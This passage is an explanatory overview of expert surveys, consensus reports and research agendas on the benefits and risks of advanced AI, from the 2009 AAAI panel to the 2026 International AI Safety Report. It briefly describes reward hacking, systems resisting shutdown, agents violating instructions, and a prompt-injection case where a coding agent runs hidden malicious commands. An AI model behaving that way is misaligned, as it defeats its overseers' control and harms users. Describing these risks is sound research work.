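# Expert surveys and position papers on the benefits and risks of advanced AI

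## What are these documents and how are they made?

Expert surveys and position papers on advanced AI record what AI researchers and other specialists expect the technology to do, which benefits and dangers they foresee, and what they want laboratories and governments to do in response. The first date from 2009 and the latest from autumn 2026. They exist because the central questions concern events that have not happened. For example, there are no past cases to show how often machines that outperform people at all work make a society richer or destroy it. Researchers therefore use expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for structured judgements, often probabilities, where data are missing.

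Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who ran two of the largest surveys, warn in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that their respondents, though specialists in AI, may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that influence AI's development. They treat the answers as one source of evidence among several.

Three terms recur in almost all the documents. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for instance to engineer a virus. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the difficulty of alignment to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Alignment mainly addresses loss of control. Misuse needs other remedies,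 because a system that faithfully serves its user will also serve a user who means harm.

### The kinds of document

The simplest kind is a one-off survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. Some people at the time feared superhuman machines within decades, while others considered the idea science fiction, and Müller and Bostrom wanted to know how opinion was distributed. They sent four groups of experts a brief questionnaire about when machines might reach a high general level of intelligence, how fast things would move after that, and what risks would follow. The results cover only those groups in those two years, and other groups might have answered differently.

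Tracking changes in expert opinion requires repeated surveys. If the same questions go to a new sample each time, a shift in the answers is hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed their minds or different researchers may have answered. A repeated panel removes most of that doubt by surveying the same people each time. For example, the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) choose its members and send them a new set of forecasting questions each month. The results show both the spread of opinion and how it changes over time.

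A Delphi study also questions the same people more than once, but within a single exercise and after showing them each other's reasoning. The organisers pick a panel, collect members' answers and arguments, circulate them without names, and ask everyone to answer again. Suppose one member expects human-level AI in 2035 because computing keeps getting cheaper, and another expects it in 2080 because robots still struggle with housework. After reading each other's arguments, both can revise their forecasts or keep them. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues used the method in 2021 to work out which questions researchers on AI forecasting should tackle first. The last round shows what members think after exchanging arguments and where they still disagree. Anonymity reduces the influence of well-known members, but people may still move towards the middle of the group even when no argument has persuaded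 them.

A research agenda lists problems that its writers think others should study, and gives reasons. The writers choose themselves rather than being sampled, so the agenda's value depends on its arguments, and it doesn't show how many other specialists would agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American policy research organisation, includes an agenda for the forecasting field itself. It calls for independent testing of the models behind influential forecasts, new capability tests that AI systems have not already seen in training, and tracking inside the laboratories of how much AI research is now done by AI systems. It also discloses that large language models did most of the drafting, under human direction and fact-checking.

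Consensus reports are negotiated. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and has an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The report summarises the evidence in words that its contributors can accept, and records the disagreement where they cannot agree. For example, it states that "experts disagree" about whether automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, could dramatically speed up progress in the coming decade. It then cites a pilot study on the chance that AI developers will soon make six years' worth of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in two years. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 per cent. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions, gave 8 per cent. These figures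 matter because "experts disagree" on its own could describe an even split or a handful of dissenters.

A joint statement is the shortest kind of document and often the best known. Organisers write a text and invite people to sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, from 2023, is a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short because, in their view, people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. A signature shows only that someone agrees with that sentence, so a person who puts the risk at 1 per cent and a person who puts it at 50 per cent can both sign in good faith. The list of signatories also leaves out people who saw the text and declined, so readers can't tell what share of those who saw it signed.

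People who sign a position paper sometimes want more than it requests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like the laboratories to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

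### The two recurring surveys

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the older of the two. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run it four times. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. (The same page describes the 2024 edition as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which its own figure for 2023 contradicts.)

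Until 2022 AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team found email addresses for 20,066 researchers. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 15 per cent of the people reached answered at least one question. Each respondent could claim 50 dollars. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace explains in *FAQ* (2025) that the team left out any mention of risk to avoid getting replies mainly from researchers who were worried about it.

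AI Impacts shows most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that it can fit more questions in. A headline about "2,778 researchers" may therefore be based on far fewer answers. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence and 774 answered a related one about full automation of labour.

ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to ignore tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, not what is adopted. Full automation of labour is the point at which, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 respondents, taken together, gave a 50 per cent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second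 only by 2116, although the definitions look nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ so much, and a date from this survey means little without its definition.

LEAP began in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, runs it and plans to continue until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population.

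LEAP's organisers choose its experts by judging their standing, whereas an ESPAI respondent needs only a paper at the right venue. But this lets LEAP include economists and policy specialists, whom a list of conference authors mostly leaves out. The organisers also favour questions that can be settled within a few years, such as what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars will provide by the end of 2030. The institute can later check who was right, which is much harder with ESPAI's questions about the long run. Each monthly wave has a theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on possible benefits.

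### How to read a reported probability

When a researcher gives an event a probability of 5 per cent, the number is a degree of belief, usually reached without a calculation. The event seems about as likely to that person as drawing the only marked ball from a bag of twenty.

A survey then has to turn many such numbers into one, and the method makes a large difference. Take five people who answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 per cent. The median is the middle answer when all of them stand in order, here 5. The mean is the sum divided by the number of people:

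(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 65) / 5 = 81 / 5 = 16.2

In 2023, AI Impacts reported the same median of 5 per cent and mean of 16.2 per cent for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The five invented answers show how both figures can be true at once. If the most worried person's answer rises from 65 to 90, the mean rises to 21.2. If it falls to 20 instead, the mean falls to 7.2. The median stays at 5 in both cases. The median therefore describes a typical respondent but doesn't show how worried the most alarmed minority is, while a few high answers can raise the mean far above what most people said. Neither figure is the percentage of researchers who expect extinction.

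Dates need one more step. ESPAI respondents do not simply name a year. Half of them give the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a milestone, and half give the chance for each of three fixed time spans. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, F(t), which rises from 0 towards 1 as the year t gets later. It then averages the curves of all n respondents:

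average(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The headline year is the one in which the respondents' average probability reaches 50 per cent. It is easy to misread because the average can be 50 per cent even when no respondent thinks the chance is even. If one respondent is sure that the milestone will come by 2035 and another is sure that it will not come before 2080, their average is 50 per cent for all 45 years between.

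The conditions in a question also affect what an answer means. In ESPAI's question on long-run effects, respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. A person who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of that, and a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad result if it happens, would answer 10 per cent, even though they put the unconditional chance of disaster by that route at 5 per cent. A time limit changes the meaning too, because a 5 per cent risk within a hundred years is a stronger claim than a 5 per cent risk at any time.

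Some percentages in these documents are estimates of a share, not probabilities. For example, the median LEAP expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18 per cent of US work hours in 2030. For another LEAP question, panel members estimated what share of their fellow members would, at the end of 2030, pick a scenario of "rapid" progress as the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23 per cent. Readers cannot convert this into a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, because a member could give the same number whether almost certain of that share or guessing. The institute reworded its summary after readers pointed this out.

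### The main documents in order

- 2008–09: The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convenes a panel on the long-term future of AI. Seth Baum and colleagues run an early expert survey in 2009.
- 2012–13: Müller and Bostrom question four groups of experts.
- 2015: Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark publish a research agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.
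- 2016: First edition of ESPAI.
- 2022: Second edition of ESPAI.
- 2023: The Future of Life Institute's open letter calls for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement, and the third ESPAI follows in October.
- 2024: Fourth edition of ESPAI.
- 2025: First *International AI Safety Report* in January; LEAP starts in June.
- February 2026: Second edition of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.
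- July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by employees of AI companies.
- September 2026: The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), a survey of people who work in national security.

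## What did the first panels and research agendas say?

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, asked colleagues to study where AI might lead in the long run. He told the New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that computer scientists would eventually have to "make some sort of statement or assessment", because people outside the field were increasingly vocal about intelligent machines. Much of that talk went back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which smart machines design smarter ones, and so on. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the term "singularity" for the resulting upheaval.

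AAAI lists 25 panel members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. They met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California where molecular biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The chairs chose the site partly because of that earlier meeting. But in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) stress how different the two situations were. The biologists had just halted some experiments and needed to respond urgently to a new technique. AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI scientists often called the pace disappointing.

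One of the panel's three working groups considered popular fears about the pace and control of AI. Its members doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, a singularity or a "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", and they wanted AI scientists to explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely. Even so, the panel recommended research on how to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's possible behaviours, to reduce surprises. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", since technical work on the different versions would help people judge how likely each one is.

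Another group looked at nearer problems, including privacy, the handover of control between people and machines, and misuse by criminals and hostile governments. Horvitz and Selman knew of no malicious use of AI at the time, but they could imagine malware that studies a person for a long time and then acts in secret. They recommended starting defensive research before there was any evidence of such attacks. The remaining group, on law and ethics, asked who is liable when an autonomous system does costly damage that nobody foresaw, and how people will respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

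The interim report is optimistic overall. Panel members expected large gains in healthcare, transport, education, commerce, information retrieval and science. The New York Times gave a darker account, reporting that the researchers discussed threats to jobs and agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said he had arrived "very optimistic" and left wanting to speak out more, especially about the amount of data that companies and others collect on people's private lives.

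The panel has clear limits as evidence of expert opinion. The interim report contains no votes or probabilities, so "overall skepticism" could mean that 15 of 25 members were skeptical or that 24 were. Almost all the members were computer scientists, and the association's president convened the panel. AAAI's page on the panel links to the chairs' report and to slides from a briefing, but not to a final report.

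Selman's slides in *Intelligence Explosion*, from a talk at a conference in Puerto Rico on 4 January 2015, describe the mood of 2009 as favouring careful study without urgency. The warnings came from outside AI, and panel members found them too alarmist. Five years later he saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. For half a century researchers had built methods for reasoning and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the perception, and now they could connect those methods to perception that worked. Selman credited neural networks for the progress in perception. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed far more computing power and data.

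Selman added that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had by then moved away from neural networks. That failure makes the panel's judgement about pace less reliable, because its members knew the field as well as anyone. It does not show that they were wrong about an intelligence explosion, which is a separate claim. The change of sentiment is Selman's own impression, not a survey result. He saw no consensus on what to do. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but not to restrict the underlying technology, which driverless cars also need. He preferred safeguards inside the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate AI module that monitors the main one.

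### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz concluded from the AAAI panel that many of its questions were too large for a single exercise. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford University, which accepted it that June. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes a standing committee with rotating membership that recruits a new study panel every five years. Each panel spends a year assessing how AI is developing and how it affects people, and publishes its findings. Later panels can therefore check what earlier ones expected.

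The memo lists eighteen topics: technical trends and surprises, opportunities, delays in putting AI to use, privacy, democracy, law, ethics, economics, warfare, crime, collaboration with machines, human cognition, safety and autonomy, loss of control, psychology, public communication, neuroscience, and the philosophy of mind. Under democracy, for example, Horvitz asks what happens when people can train systems to change how others vote without their noticing. Under safety, he asks whether a system could recognise that it does not know enough to act, and ask a person for help.

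Horvitz made delay a separate topic because he thought it was already causing deaths. Machine learning could improve healthcare, but hospitals had not widely adopted it. He expected such missed opportunities to continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about AI. He treated loss of control more cautiously. He asked how it might happen and what could make it less likely, but he also wrote that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted". Research could ease them by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible, or help prevent those outcomes if they are feasible. He also worried that fear of losing control could slow or stop valuable research.

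The study, now known as AI100, is still running and returns to the same standing questions every five years. Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist who sat on the 2009 panel, chairs its standing committee. The yearly *AI Index*, a collection of data on the field, also began within the study, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes the study's newest report, which appeared in November 2026 and deals with AI's move into everyday life. In the Max Planck Society's *AI has become a major force shaping our world*, Iyad Rahwan, a member of the report's panel, discusses the growing concentration of AI power, which was not among the eighteen topics of 2014.

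### The 2015 letter and research agenda

Selman spoke at a closed conference that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, held from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on economics, human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Journalists could not attend, and nobody could share a speaker's remarks without permission. The conference produced an open letter and a longer research agenda with the same title.

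The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, calls for more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and states the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". More than 8,000 people signed, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had long warned about superintelligence. At least eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel also signed, among them Horvitz, Selman and Mitchell. Such a broad group could sign because the letter mentions "potential pitfalls" without naming any.

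*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first printed in 2015) divides its agenda into short-term and long-term research. The short-term part has three sections. The section on economics covers automation, inequality and policies to soften their effects. The section on law and ethics covers liability for driverless cars, trade-offs between human injury and material damage, autonomous weapons, privacy, and the professional duties of computer scientists. The section on computer science for robust AI covers verification, validity, security and control.

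Verification means proving that a system meets its stated requirements. Russell and colleagues give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers checked mathematically against a specification to rule out crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify. The designers of a driverless car know only part of the environment it will meet, and the car's software may go on learning. A proof about such a system has a conditional form:

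if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ

Here φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world and ψ for their requirements. Even if the proof is correct, the result can be bad because φ is false in practice or ψ is the wrong requirement. Validity is the problem of avoiding such results. Suppose the designers of a robot vacuum cleaner require it to pick up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. The designers should have required a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

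Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system. The agenda cites a US military research programme to build hardware and software together to block flaws like the "Heartbleed" bug, which had recently exposed much of the internet to attack. Control means that people can still intervene once the system is running. If a driverless car can hand control back to its driver, for example, its designers have to work out when it should do so and how to make the handover safe.

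The long-term half assumes that researchers may one day build systems that learn as broadly as people and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell and colleagues do not estimate the chance of this. They need only that it is not negligible, and compare research on the problem to home insurance. The four technical headings return, but each problem becomes harder:

- In verification, the new difficulty is a system that rewrites itself many times over. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot straightforwardly prove the reliability of another system like itself. A program therefore cannot, in the obvious way, prove that its successor is trustworthy.
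- In validity, the task grows from specifying a clean floor to specifying human values, which is the alignment problem. Nobody can yet translate even a body of law into a formal goal, and a literal translation would work badly, because legislators rely on people to interpret laws sensibly. The agenda suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do.
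- In security, the danger may come from the AI system itself. The agenda proposes research on "containers" that limit what a system can affect if its designers have not solved validity and control.
- In control, the system may have reasons to resist. It cannot finish its task if someone switches it off, so avoiding shutdown is a natural subgoal for almost any task, and so is acquiring resources. The agenda calls for work on "corrigible" systems, which do not try to prevent people from stopping or changing them.

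The agenda also calls for research on the intelligence explosion itself and quotes the 2009 interim report in support. The quotation includes the panel's "overall skepticism" about an explosion, but an ellipsis replaces the rest of the sentence, in which the panel also doubts that people will lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The quotation appears in the agenda's section on control, which is also the subject of the omitted words. A reader who knows the panel only from this quotation would think it less sceptical than it was.

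Within days of the conference, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave 10 million dollars for research grants, mostly for technical work, according to a 15 January announcement by CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. He explained that "all these leading AI researchers" were "saying that AI safety is important", though the letter they had signed does not contain the word "safety". In July the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about 7 million dollars, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Three projects were about learning human preferences from behaviour, and others were about AI systems that explain their decisions, the economic effects of AI, and "meaningful human control" of weapons. Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI and another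 member of the 2009 panel, received a grant to study how a learning system can detect that it is failing to cope with a new situation.

The charitable funder Open Philanthropy contributed 1,186,000 dollars of this total. Its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praises the quality of the proposals but sees a serious risk that the research will not be useful. It also notes that the winning projects under-represented deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which Selman had just credited with changing researchers' minds. One possible reason was that the organisers told finalists that requests under 100,000 dollars had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

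### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the next agenda, started from that technique. It was written by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of the 2015 programme's grants supported Paul Christiano, a co-author, and Dario Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review the programme's applications. Another co-author, John Schulman, backed *Pacing the Frontier* ten years later.

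"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design of an AI system, so the term excludes deliberate harm. The paper sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the running example.

The designers may have given the robot the wrong objective in one of two ways. If it earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase in its path, which is a negative side effect. If it earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it may switch off its camera or cover the mess up. The paper calls this reward hacking, and the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is an earlier example.

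Sometimes the designers know the right objective but cannot check often whether the robot is meeting it. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones. Asking everyone in the office about every object would settle each case, but it would be impractical. The robot has to learn from a few answers, and the problem of making this work is called scalable oversight.

The remaining two problems come from learning. Safe exploration means that the robot should try different ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift occurs when a robot that has learned to clean offices goes to work in a factory, where the same habits may be dangerous. Similarly, a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings does badly with noise and unfamiliar accents, and is usually too confident in its wrong transcriptions.

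For each problem Amodei and colleagues propose solutions and look for the flaws in them. Take side effects. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. Let s₀ be the state of the room at the start, sₜ its state at time t, and d a measure of the distance between two states. The robot then loses reward in proportion to

d(sₜ, s₀)

With this penalty, the robot would resist every change, including changes that people make. If someone moved a chair, it would have a reason to move the chair back. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measure d is also a problem because it depends on how the designers describe the room. A spinning fan could be either a constant feature or a continuous change.

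*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* deliberately used cleaning robots as its example. Public debate had concentrated on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and the paper argues that a productive discussion of accidents does not require "these extreme scenarios". In a conversation published by Conn (2016) in *Transcript*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked Amodei how he had come to write the paper. Amodei found the work of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on superintelligence, thought-provoking, but as a researcher he wanted to stay close to systems that people were already building. He was looking for a "middle space" between far-future speculation and a scattered technical literature. His co-author, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called the paper's five problems "minor issues today" that would matter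 more in future systems.

This framing suited a divided field, because researchers could work on reward hacking whether or not they feared superintelligence. Andrew Ng, who had sat on the 2009 panel, compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute had watched researchers at White House meetings that summer insist that only short-term problems deserved attention, then describe problems of control and transparency in their own work. The framing was also narrow, since Amodei and colleagues list privacy, fairness, economic policy and the deliberate abuse of AI as neighbouring subjects and leave them to others. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues took a wider view of safety, adding questions about monitoring AI systems and about their effects on society as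 a whole.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar, which opened with a two-day workshop for the 2015 grant recipients (Conn, *Beneficial AI 2017*, 2017). The organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) describes how they collected opinions from existing reports, distilled them into a list of principles, and surveyed the participants before the meeting. Small groups then revised the list on site, sometimes writing several competing versions of one principle. In a final survey everyone rated each version, and the organisers kept only those that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

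The result was 23 principles, which 5,720 people have since signed. The 90 per cent rule makes them better evidence of agreement than the 2015 letter, because the participants judged each principle separately. The rule also favours general wording. Few people would vote against the principle that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible", but it does not specify what a laboratory should do.

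The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain five principles on research, including one that calls for developers to cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety. Thirteen more cover ethics and values, including privacy, shared prosperity, value alignment, human control and the avoidance of an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five cover longer-term issues and differ clearly from the advice of the 2009 panel, which also met at Asilomar and advised scientists to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion. The 2017 principles call for "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves, and for planning for "catastrophic or existential risks". They do not predict that such systems will be built, and one principle says only that, "there being no consensus", strong assumptions about the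 upper limits of AI should be avoided.

Some signatories still found the principle too strong. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as written but was bothered because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was far more worried about job losses and about terrorists who might program an AI system to kill. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, considered the principles' transparency requirements much too narrow. They require explanations when an AI system causes harm or takes part in a court decision, but he argued that many actions of advanced systems will be too complex and subtle for people to notice at all. The State of California later supported all 23 principles in a resolution, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023).

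### Gains, dangers and who should act

| Document | Gains | Dangers | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz and Selman, 2009 | Healthcare, transport, education, commerce, science | Criminal and hostile use, threats to privacy, unclear liability | AI scientists, with help from ethicists, psychologists and lawyers |
| Horvitz, 2014 | Healthcare, education, science, government, support for human memory and attention | Slow adoption, political manipulation, crime, autonomous weapons, loss of control, exaggerated fear | A standing committee at Stanford and its five-yearly panels |
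| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Possibly an end to disease and poverty | Unemployment and inequality, autonomous weapons, wrong specifications, systems that resist shutdown | Researchers in AI, security, economics, law and philosophy |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Medicine, science, transport | Accidents caused by poor design | Machine-learning researchers |
| Future of Life Institute, 2017 | Widely shared prosperity, tools that help and empower people | Corner-cutting in a race, an arms race in weapons, catastrophic or existential risks | Researchers and developers, in exchange with policymakers |

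The dangers described in the five documents change more than the benefits do. Benefits to healthcare and science appear early and remain in later documents. The 2009 panel doubted that loss of control would happen, while participants in the 2017 conference wanted people to plan for it. None of the documents gives a probability for loss of control, so they show which dangers specialists were willing to name in public, but not how likely they thought those dangers were.

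The last column varies least, since all five documents place the main responsibility on researchers, who also wrote them. Russell and colleagues raise policy questions, but mostly as topics for study, and the Asilomar principle on policymakers recommends only a "constructive and healthy exchange" with them. None of the documents recommends that governments restrict AI development. By contrast, the same institute's March 2023 letter called on laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and its September 2025 letter called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

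## How do consensus reports catalogue the risks today?

Researchers wrote the early agendas mainly for other researchers. Governments became an important audience after November 2023, when leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, commissioned a shared assessment of the evidence. That assessment became the International AI Safety Report, with editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The United Nations General Assembly set up its own scientific panel in 2025, which published a preliminary report in July 2026.

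Three other sources cover similar ground with less government involvement: AAAI's March 2025 report on the future of AI research, the May 2025 Singapore Consensus on research priorities, and the One Hundred Year Study's reports, published every five years.

### Who writes the reports

Yoshua Bengio leads the team of just over 30 people who write the International AI Safety Report. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one adviser. China is among the 29, but the United States is not. American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to figures in the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

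Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. Senior advisers, the nominees, and reviewers from industry and civil society then comment on a full draft, and the writers decide which changes to make. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers, although the report assesses their products. Governments have more power over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than over this one, because they approve the panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. The AI report is negotiated only in a looser sense, since its writers have the last word but want many governments to keep supporting the project.

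The UN panel has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and Bengio also helped write the Singapore Consensus. Because their contributors overlap, these documents do not independently confirm each other when they agree.

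Governments have no formal role in the One Hundred Year Study. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the study's latest panel as 12 people led by Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist. AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, convened its 2025 panel, as Horvitz had convened one in 2008.

### How they sort the risks

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks into three groups by how the harm comes about. The first is malicious use, its term for misuse. The second is malfunctions, in which a system does something that neither its developers nor its users wanted. The third is systemic risks, which come from the widespread use of AI across society and can arise even if every system works as designed and every user means well. For example, employees may rely on a good AI assistant for so long that they stop checking its work and lose the ability to do so.

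The groups stayed the same in both editions, but their contents changed:

| Group | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
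| Systemic risks | Labour market, unequal research capacity between countries, market concentration, environment, privacy, copyright | Labour market, human autonomy |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a shorter list because it covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because bias or copyright has become less of a problem. The narrower scope reflects a judgment that careful analysis would be most useful where uncertainty was greatest. It is also meant to complement the UN panel, which covers the broader effects. The section on human autonomy deals with people who trust AI output without enough scrutiny, and with "AI companion" apps, which have tens of millions of users. A small share of those users show signs of growing loneliness.

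Some cases fit more than one group. For example, attackers can hide instructions in a document that an AI coding agent will read, so that the agent runs malicious commands on the user's computer. This is malicious use because the attacker intends harm, but it is also a malfunction because the agent obeyed text it should only have read. A developer could reduce the risk by fixing the agent, even if nobody caught the attacker.

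The International AI Safety Report and the European Union's AI Act also use "systemic risk" differently. The Act applies the term to risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models, as the report notes. A severe loss of control would be a systemic risk by that definition, but the report lists it as a malfunction.

The United Nations panel organises its report mainly by area of life, with chapters on AI science, social applications, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, culture and child safety, and governance. Eight general findings precede the chapters. Three concern the concentration of AI development in a few companies and countries, the neglect of most languages, and the many countries with little influence over how AI develops. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no risk section on any of these three subjects. The panel's wide membership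 may help explain the emphasis, though the work was also divided between the two reports.

The two reports classify loss of control differently. Bengio's team defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Their report places this risk beside reliability problems such as invented facts and faulty code. The UN panel lists loss of control under "agentic AI" (systems that plan and act on their own), along with cyberattacks, influence operations and faster scientific discovery.

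The choice affects which remedies seem natural. If loss of control is classed as a malfunction, the obvious response is for developers to test their systems better and add safeguards. The UN panel presents it as a danger that grows as people give AI systems more freedom to act, so it also asks who is liable when an agent causes harm and who is responsible for stopping it. These approaches can be combined, but calling loss of control a malfunction makes it easier to overlook decisions by the companies and public bodies that deploy agents.

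The reports also give different impressions of how close the danger is. In February, Bengio's team judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July, the UN panel warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking and that evidence of agents violating their instructions was accumulating. Both statements can be true, because an agent can disobey an instruction without permanently escaping human control.

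### From risks to research priorities

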